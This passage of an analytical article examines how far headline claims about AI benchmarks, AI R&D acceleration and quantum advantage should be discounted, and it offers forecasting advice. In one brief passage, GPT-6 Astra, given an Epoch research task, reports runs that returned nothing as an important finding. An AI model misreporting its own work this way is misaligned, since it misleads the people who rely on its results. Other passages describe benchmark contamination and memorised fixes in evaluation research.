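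Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and had complained about its treatment there. That is a reason to check their account of the Arena's policies, but it hardly affects the test with identical copies. Such selective reporting could easily decide which company came first in a given week, but a 20-point gap is too small to explain the difference between one year's models and the next year's.

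### The bug fixes that models remembered

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix bugs in real software. For each problem, the model gets a bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code from before the fix. It writes its own fix without seeing the tests used to grade it, and succeeds only if its code passes all of them. In 2024 OpenAI and a group of engineers reviewed 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure of coding ability.

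OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark in February 2026. The best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. To find out whether the models or the problems were causing the remaining failures, OpenAI took the 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six engineers examine each one. They found serious flaws in 82 of the problems (59.4 per cent).

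The most common flaw was a test that only one way of writing the fix could pass. In one case, the tests called a function named "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the bug report, so a correct fix failed unless the model happened to choose that name. Other tests checked for fixes that weren't in the problem description. One problem described a single fault in a mathematical routine, but the original programmer had fixed three at once, and the tests covered all three.

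OpenAI picked problems that o3 tended to fail, so the 59.4 per cent flaw rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems still make up 16.4 per cent of the full 500. If the other problems were fair, a model that solved all of those and none of the flawed ones would score 83.6 per cent, not far above where the leading models had stalled.

Flawed tests make models look worse than they are, but OpenAI also found contamination, which makes them look better. Its GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems required a setting that the bug report did not ask for. The model's written reasoning included that setting and a guess about which later version of the software had introduced it.

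OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. Because GPT-5 had the answers, a separate AI judge checked that it had not revealed too much in the strongest cases. All three models could reproduce parts of some problems or fixes. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a problem's text and the exact lines changed by the fix when given only the problem's identification number. Models that had seen a problem were also more likely to solve it, though OpenAI did not estimate how many points this added to any model's score.

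OpenAI is not a neutral judge of SWE-bench Verified, because its competitors also advertise their scores on it. But Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified*, which reports Epoch's own results, also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

Scores kept rising anyway. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 95 per cent, according to Towards AI's *TAI #209*. That is 25 failures on 500 problems, so Fable must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI's engineers had found flawed. It may have remembered the fixes or become good at guessing what unstated tests require, but the score doesn't show which.

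Fable scored 80 per cent on SWE-bench Pro, a better and harder test. OpenAI found much rarer and milder contamination there, and no model could recite a complete fix. So memory probably explains some of the 95 per cent, but Fable could clearly repair software it had not memorised.

### Whether a test measures what its name promises

A benchmark can be free of all these faults and still measure the wrong thing. Psychologists use the term construct validity for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. A reasoning test has construct validity if the models that score well on it are better at reasoning.

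In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles on language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found that weak links between tasks and the abilities they were meant to measure led to poorly supported claims, and they published a checklist for benchmark designers. Only 16 per cent of the articles used statistical tests to compare models. If errors are independent, two models scoring around 80 per cent on a 500-problem test have to differ by about five points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and developers regularly promote smaller leads.

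*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies two ideas from psychology to 56 benchmarks. Tests of the same ability should agree with each other, and tests of different abilities should not agree too closely. If tests of different abilities do, they are probably measuring the same thing.

A model can lead on an overall index but trail on a particular skill, as GPT-6 Astra did at its launch. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, with 166 points to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. Somebody choosing a model for programming by its overall rank would therefore have picked the one with the lower programming score. Astra may still have been a good choice, since the early testers at Latent Space thought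 it was among the first models to be fully capable AI engineers.

### From passing tests to finished work

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has checked whether code that passes automated tests is good enough to use. In 2025 it gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the tests on 38 per cent of them, but none of the passing code could be merged into the project without further work. It often lacked documentation or tests of its own. In 2026 METR asked maintainers of projects in SWE-bench Verified to review code that had passed the benchmark, and they would have rejected about half of it.

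The second study used later models, and the two studies differ too much to show a trend. Both also treated the model's first submission as final, whereas a human programmer would normally get comments and try again. Still, a model that passes 80 per cent of such tests may produce acceptable code only about 40 per cent of the time.

Workplace records show what happens after code is written. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI tools raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share later reversed did not rise.

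These results are more consistent than they first appear. AI helped people write much more code, and the code was not noticeably more likely to break things. But people still have to review the code, test it and decide what is worth releasing, and those steps did not speed up nearly as much. The second result also needs some caution, because developers can split their work into smaller changes when management demands twice as many, and a change may be unnecessary even if nobody reverses it.

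Outside programming, several benchmarks now use tasks that people would pay for. One, the Remote Labor Index, gives AI agents complete freelance projects and scores them on whether a client would accept the result. The best agent produced acceptable work on 2.5 per cent of the projects in late 2025. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports a top score of 4.17 per cent for mid-2026, achieved by Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's newer models have since overtaken. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) examine this index and two similar benchmarks, and expect progress on them to go along with real usefulness. But the tasks are neatly defined and largely self-contained, so even very high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole job.

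Epoch AI tried to test AI on something closer to a whole job by using its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes a February 2026 trial in which an Epoch researcher gave AI some of his regular tasks, and the AI failed all of them. In October, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) expanded the experiment in *We tried to automate Epoch* to tasks such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

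The failures were not trivial. In a trial experiment on other models, Astra gave them so little room to answer that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then reported the empty runs as an important finding about the models' abilities. Fable produced a chart too crowded to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch's house style to copy.

A model that scores 65 per cent on individual requirements may be much less than two-thirds of the way to automation, because it may rarely meet all of a task's requirements at once. Suppose a task has ten requirements, and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one. At 65 per cent per requirement, it gets all ten right about once in 75 tries. At 90 per cent it does so about a third of the time, and at 98 per cent about four times in five. Usefulness can therefore stay near zero while the score climbs steadily, then rise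 very quickly. Real requirements are not independent or equally difficult, but the general pattern probably holds.

Fable 5.1 usually makes an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt, so Epoch now partly automates that task and has removed it from its test. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test of what AI can't yet do, but it means the remaining tasks are always the ones AI fails. A reader who looks only at the latest results could miss how many tasks have been removed.

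Newer models have not changed this conclusion so far. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, and none met the standard for an employee.

### Claude Mythos Preview under outside review

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview was a major advance in finding software vulnerabilities and working out how to exploit them. It considered the model too dangerous for general release, so it gave access to selected organisations through Project Glasswing to help them secure their own software. Sceptics suspected marketing, and some pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar scores and had caused no catastrophe.

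Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) brought together the public evidence. It begins by splitting Anthropic's claim into two parts, finding weaknesses and exploiting them. Finding a weakness might mean spotting a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out the precise input that corrupts the memory in a way that helps an attacker, for example by letting them run any program they like.

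For exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with a range of 1 to 5 months.

The sceptics were partly right, however. Mythos Preview had two versions, and some of the published comparisons used the early one, which was close to GPT-5.5. Several tests in those comparisons were also nearly saturated, so even the stronger version that Glasswing members received could not score much higher. The gap became clear only on newer and harder tests.

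Those tests also had problems. ExploitGym tests whether models can take control of software through 898 known weaknesses, but its designers estimate that only 60 to 70 per cent of the weaknesses can be used this way. Epoch therefore treated 65 per cent as a perfect score, so a model that exploited half of the feasible weaknesses would score 50 per cent rather than 32.5. The conclusions did not depend on using exactly 65 per cent.

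Much of the benchmark data came from AI companies' own reports, and the scoring rules varied. Some tests counted a single attempt, while one of OpenAI's allowed twelve. This makes the British government test in the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* especially valuable. The institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. Mythos Preview completed one of the institute's simulated networks in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

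The claim about exploitation held up, but the tests that confirmed it did not stay useful for long. ExploitBench was one of the new benchmarks that could still separate the leading models in June, but by September OpenAI reported a score of 100 per cent on it for GPT-6 Astra.

The evidence on finding weaknesses looks even more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Publicly recorded serious weaknesses across 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above their 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, judged Mythos Preview to be as good as elite human researchers.

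However, Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so people were also searching much harder for weaknesses than before. The security company AISLE claims that some small, freely available models can recognise several of the weaknesses that Anthropic showcased. When Mythos Preview examined curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, it found one minor weakness and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding weaknesses than the earlier tools.

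Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding weaknesses, but that earlier models were too. The new model's main advantages were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at identifying which weaknesses mattered, which saves people a lot of checking.

For this half of the claim, Anthropic's model did have a baseline, which was its predecessors running on the same budget. McGreivy and Hakim's rule of comparing solvers at equal accuracy or equal running time applies here, with money in place of time. An outsider could settle much of the question by running an older model and Mythos Preview on the same code search with equal budgets, but the public evidence that Epoch gathered includes no such test.

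## How a forecaster can discount a headline claim

A forecaster who reads that a quantum chip beat a supercomputer by a factor of 180 million has to estimate how much of that lead will last, then decide whether it matters for the question being forecast. No published source seems to give a procedure for this. The procedure below is inferred from the history of quantum advantage claims, and its adjustments are judgements, so another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

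### Splitting the ratio into powers of ten

Headline ratios range from about 2 to more than 10^30, so it is easier to work with logarithms. Let L be the base-10 logarithm of the announced ratio. The expected lead, in powers of ten, is then

M = L − K − J

K is the reduction available from existing methods that the announcement did not use. J is the reduction from methods that nobody has published yet. If M falls below zero, the older machine is faster.

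For Sycamore in 2019, the claimed lead L was 9.2 powers of ten. IBM's disk method made K about 6.2, which left a lead of about 3 powers of ten, or a factor of 1,100. Later programs had to speed up the classical calculation by only three more powers of ten to match Sycamore, and by 2024 they had sped it up by almost four.

The next step is to mark each side of the ratio as measured or estimated. K applies to both kinds, because even a measured time can come from a weak rival. An estimated time can also be wrong in either direction. LaRose notes that Gray and Kourtis's estimate for Sycamore's task, 195 days on Summit, assumed a program running at 68 per cent of the machine's peak speed. Another team's estimate assumed 100 per cent, though its program had reached only about 15 per cent in practice. An untested classical estimate can therefore be too low by a factor of five or more, though a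 better algorithm could also show it to be far too high.

J is harder to estimate because classical times have not fallen steadily. This table shows how far some of them fell after the announcement, with K and J combined.

| Claim | First classical estimate | Later figure | Months between | Fall in powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycamore, 53 qubits | 10,000 years | 15 hours | 25 | 6.8 |
| Jiuzhang | 2.5 billion years | About an hour | 30 | 13 |
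| BlueQubit, peaked circuits | 3.2 million years | An hour or less | 4 | At least 10 |
| IBM, line without T gates | 10^25 seconds | 21 minutes | 6 | 22 |
| Sycamore, 67 qubits | 10,000 years | 3,600 years | 20 | 0.4 |
| Sycamore, 70 qubits | 50 years | 62 years | 20 | None |

Estimates collapsed when somebody found a method that suited the task and otherwise hardly moved, so the average fall of about nine powers of ten is a poor discount to apply to a new claim. A forecaster would do better to estimate the probability of a collapse within the forecast period, and then whether a collapse of the usual size would close the gap. Across all 24 quantum claims, the chance of being overturned within 18 months was about 32 per cent, but the rate for the same kind of task is a better starting point.

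Three circumstances should move that starting point. The first is how hard specialists have already tried to improve the baseline. When McGreivy and Hakim replaced the baselines in ten machine-learning papers, nine of the replacements were at least 100 times faster. So if a company chose its own baseline and no specialist has examined it, a K of 2 is a sensible first guess. If the baseline is a library that experts have tuned for years, K may be close to zero.

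A forecaster can also check whether outsiders can get the exact problem and the machine's output. Publishing them makes an early refutation more likely, but it also makes the claim's survival better evidence that it is true. A claim that outsiders can't test may go unrefuted for years without becoming more credible.

Finally, the forecaster should consider who ran the test. If only the claimant did, the forecaster should widen the range of their estimate and usually lower its midpoint. If an outside team with access to the underlying data tested the claim, the forecaster can remove part of that discount, even if the team can't publish everything.

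### Nineteen seconds against a century

In September 2026 the news site ScienceAlert ran Starr's *IBM's Quantum Computer Completes in 19 Seconds...*, whose full headline compares those 19 seconds with a possible century on a supercomputer. Only the article itself explains that the century is an estimate for one method and that better algorithms could shorten it.

The claim comes from an earlier version of BlueQubit's paper, *Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers*. The researchers ran a circuit of 36 cycles and 918 two-qubit gates on 61 of the 120 qubits in IBM's Nighthawk r2 chip. They later replaced this circuit with the 78-qubit one, for which they claim a much larger advantage.

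The experimenters measured the chip's 19 seconds. They could not score the strings directly, because computing the exact amplitude of just one would take all of Frontier about two days, so they used patch scores and forwards-and-backwards runs, as Google had. The two methods agreed at every depth compared, from 20 to 40 cycles, and gave a fidelity of about 0.002 at 36 cycles. The best spoofing program they tried, which cuts the chip into pieces, scored about a tenth as much. The chip therefore probably did the task, and its side of the ratio needs little discount.

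The classical runtime, 110 years on Frontier, is an estimate. Dividing it by 19 seconds gives a ratio of about 180 million, so L is 8.3.

The researchers call their estimate favourable to the classical side because it assumes unlimited memory. But the estimate treats each of ten million amplitudes as a separate computation. As with the 78-qubit circuit, a program with unlimited memory would finish far sooner by storing the full state. At about 32 operations per amplitude for each two-qubit gate, that program would take Frontier 2.3 days. Under the paper's own memory assumption, the chip's lead is therefore a factor of about 10,000, not 180 million.

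That program couldn't run on Frontier because storing the state would take 18 exabytes, about 24 times the machine's combined memory and storage. A practical program would have to reuse work between strings within the available space. Such reuse cut the estimate for Zuchongzhi's 60-qubit circuit by a factor of about 100,000. For Google's 67-qubit, 32-cycle circuit, it cut the estimate by a factor of 180 if Frontier could use its disks as memory, and didn't reduce it otherwise. The new circuit falls between those two in the work needed to compute one amplitude. A K of 2 to 4 is therefore plausible, which would mean the task takes between four days and a year on Frontier. If K is 3, the chip is still about 200,000 times faster.

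As of early December 2026, no published reply seems to address this circuit. The November simulations by Qiu and colleagues cover IBM's structured circuits and don't apply to this one.

A forecaster estimating the chance of a matching run by 5 June 2028, 18 months from now, can best start with the record for random circuit sampling. Eight such claims are at least 18 months old, and rivals overturned none of them within 18 months. Since that record does not mean the risk is zero, a common correction adds one imaginary claim that was overturned and one that was not, which gives a chance of one in ten, or odds of 1 to 9.

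BlueQubit published the circuits, the strings and the code, which might raise the odds by half. AI systems that write fast programs and find new mathematics might raise them by another half, since the older record predates most of that help. But closing a gap of about 100,000 times would take a much bigger advance than Sycamore's rivals needed after IBM's reply, which might halve the odds. The 78-qubit circuit has also made this one a less attractive target, which might halve them again. Nobody seems to have run the simulations that would overturn the two Zuchongzhi claims of 2021, even though they should in theory take only minutes.

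The result is odds of about 1 to 16, so a reasonable forecast is a 6 per cent chance of a classical run that matches the chip's speed and fidelity. The chance of a run of the same quality at any speed might be 10 per cent. But the 110-year estimate for Frontier is much more likely to be overturned than the chip's lead, with perhaps an even chance that somebody publishes a credible estimate of less than a year.

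None of this helps much in predicting when quantum computers will break codes, because code-breaking requires error correction on a far larger scale. The paper's hardware data is more useful for that prediction than its headline. At 32 cycles, the new chip's fidelity was about 15 times the previous model's on a circuit of nearly the same size.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

The same procedure gives a very different discount for a claim about AI progress. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

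Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure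 were nearer 1.3 or 3.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

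The public can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say where they depended on withheld material. It also said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

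Here L is only 0.3. J is zero because the rival is Anthropic's own earlier rate of progress, and no future algorithm can change how fast the company's 2025 models improved. Better measurement could still shrink the ratio from 2 to 1.4. For someone who can't see the private evidence, a sensible central estimate is about 1.7, halfway between those figures on a logarithmic scale, with a range of perhaps 1.2 to 2.7. The discount is less than a tenth of a power of ten, compared with about three powers of ten for the IBM claim.

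Without METR, discounting the claim further would have been reasonable, perhaps to 1.5. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey of its own staff provided little evidence about the level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys.

Outside access can also correct a company's figure upwards. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2 and said it was plausible that the company had exceeded it. METR used figures from that version to calculate 1.97 for one leading indicator. A forecaster who had automatically discounted the public statement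 as company hype would have moved further from METR's figure.

The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but describes it as plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

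Whether the estimate supports a larger forecast is a separate question. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems drive the development of their successors, less than a year away. He acknowledges that the labs could stop, bottlenecks could appear or the estimates could be wrong. METR measured a faster rate over one year, and the extrapolation depends on that rate continuing to rise.

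METR's result is still evidence. Suppose a forecaster gave self-improvement by a certain date a 20 per cent chance, and thinks the result is twice as likely if self-improvement happens by then as if it doesn't. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, which makes the forecast 33 per cent. A forecaster who thinks progress on well-specified tasks is weak evidence about the rest of research should multiply the odds by a number closer to one than to two.

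### Single benchmarks and composite indices

METR used a composite index because single benchmarks saturate and their scores have no common unit. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that one test can clearly be harder than another without anyone knowing how much harder. METR's earlier solution was to measure tasks by how long they take human programmers, from a few seconds to many hours.

The Epoch Capabilities Index takes another approach. It assigns each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a. It then fits all of them together so that a model's expected score is close to

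1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A ten-point gap on the index can look like a tie or a breakthrough, depending on the benchmark's difficulty. For example, two hypothetical models with capabilities of 160 and 170 would score 98.2 and 99.8 per cent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.2. On a benchmark with the same steepness but a difficulty of 165, they would score 27 and 73 per cent.

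This makes a composite much better for forecasting long-term progress. One contaminated test has less influence, and the index can keep rising after old benchmarks saturate, as long as somebody adds harder ones. Adding harder ones is becoming more difficult. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI R&D were also getting harder to measure.

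Averaging benchmarks into a composite score can't remove a bias they all share. If developers tune their models to well-specified tests, averaging forty such tests doesn't make the result more relevant to messy work. An overall score also hides differences between skills, as it did for GPT-6 Astra, so a forecaster asking about programming needs a programming measure.

A forecaster can use the discounted multiplier to predict the index. Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174 in November 2026, the highest at the time, and had found in September that the best score was rising by about 14 points a year. Without further acceleration, the record would reach about 188 a year later. Multiplying the yearly rise by 1.4 gives 194, and multiplying it by 1.7 gives 198. These figures are rough because Epoch's trend and METR's comparison cover different periods and models. A median of 196 with an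 80 per cent range of 185 to 210 seems reasonable, and the lower end allows for companies holding back their strongest models.

### The forecasting record and the price of excess doubt

Early forecasts of AI benchmark scores were often far too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt organised a contest to forecast scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored about 7 per cent. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was about 13 per cent, but the actual result was 50 per cent, roughly what they had expected for 2025. However, they overestimated progress in making image classifiers resist deliberately altered pictures.

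In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, subject experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions) estimated the chance that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. The superforecasters gave this a 2.3 per cent chance and the experts in the field 8.6 per cent. Systems from two companies reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

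The results from 2025 were more mixed. In a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, which had also run the tournament, most experts did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. An existing model turned out to have done so already. But in AI Digest's survey of forecasts for the end of 2025, participants somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and underestimated AI companies' revenue.

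In 2026, the surprises again came mostly from progress being faster than expected. Mowshowitz judges METR's estimate to be several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress published in 2025. Five days after METR's report, the group behind that scenario sharply shortened its forecasts. The revision shows that even people who expected fast progress thought they had underestimated its speed, although revised forecasts aren't results.

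A scoring rule can measure the penalty for too much doubt. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. On the Olympiad question, a forecast of 2.3 per cent scored 0.955. A forecast of 20 per cent, still sceptical, would have scored 0.64.

If the event had not happened, the bolder sceptic would have scored 0.0005 and the milder one 0.04. Compared with the milder forecast, the bold one gains about 0.04 each time it is right and loses about 0.31 each time it is wrong, so it needs about eight correct dismissals to make up for one miss.

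Habitual discounting can hurt a forecaster's record more than a single bad forecast. Suppose a forecaster who learned from Sycamore to discount headline claims gives ten AI milestones a 20 per cent chance each, and seven of them happen on time. The average Brier score is 0.46, where lower is better. Saying 60 per cent every time would have scored 0.22, and saying 50 per cent, which takes no knowledge, would have scored 0.25. The forecaster mistakenly applied a discount meant for claims that depend on an estimate of a rival's performance to capabilities that a faster rival algorithm can't take away.

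### Wording a question that survives erosion

*Quantum Technologies* (2026) treats quantum advantage as a comparison between a fixed task and the best available classical algorithm, hardware, accuracy target and cost limit. A forecasting question that doesn't specify all of these can end in an argument about definitions. "Will a classical computer match IBM's Nighthawk result by 2028?" specifies almost none of them. It doesn't identify the circuit, and BlueQubit's paper moved from 61 qubits to 78 within months.

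A better version would be: "By 5 June 2028, will a classical computer have produced one million independent strings from the 61-qubit, 36-cycle circuit in BlueQubit's public repository, in 19 seconds or less and with a fidelity of at least 0.0018? The machine must have at most ten times Frontier's peak speed, and a separate group must have repeated the run by that date."

Each condition prevents a repeat of a past dispute. Naming the file stops either side from switching to an easier or harder circuit. Requiring independent strings rules out another result like the 304-second run of 2021. Requiring a run excludes untested estimates such as IBM's 2.5 days, and the fidelity condition excludes programs that reach the score without the required fidelity.

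The hardware limit matters because enough processors can make almost any parallel program fast. Manabe and colleagues set such a limit by counting one of IBM's structured circuits as feasible if a cluster of 1,024 GPUs could compute one exact amplitude within a day. The deepest feasible circuits on an open line had 86 layers with two-term gates and 44 with four-term gates. A different cluster or deadline would change these depths.

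Matched quality is the hardest condition to check, because scoring the 61-qubit strings directly is not feasible. The question should therefore name a substitute test. The same program could run BlueQubit's 20-cycle circuit, for which Frontier could score a million strings exactly in a few minutes. The judges could then compare the program's actual fidelity on that circuit with the fidelity its designers predicted. The question could also allow six extra months for the repeat, because a second group may need time to get access to a large machine.

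The Quantum Advantage Tracker is a convenient place to look for an answer. It should not be the only source, because IBM and BlueQubit helped launch it and an entry can still be awaiting review after someone has beaten it.

A forecasting question about AI should likewise specify the benchmark version, the number of attempts, the spending limit, and whether a developer's own score counts. OpenAI scored o3 at 25 per cent and Epoch scored it at 10 per cent, so a loosely worded question could have resolved either way, depending on whose score was used. A question about an index should also specify which day's scores count. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index at launch and 169 by November, presumably because Epoch had added results and refitted the scale. To measure the gap between two models, a forecaster should compare scores published on the same day.
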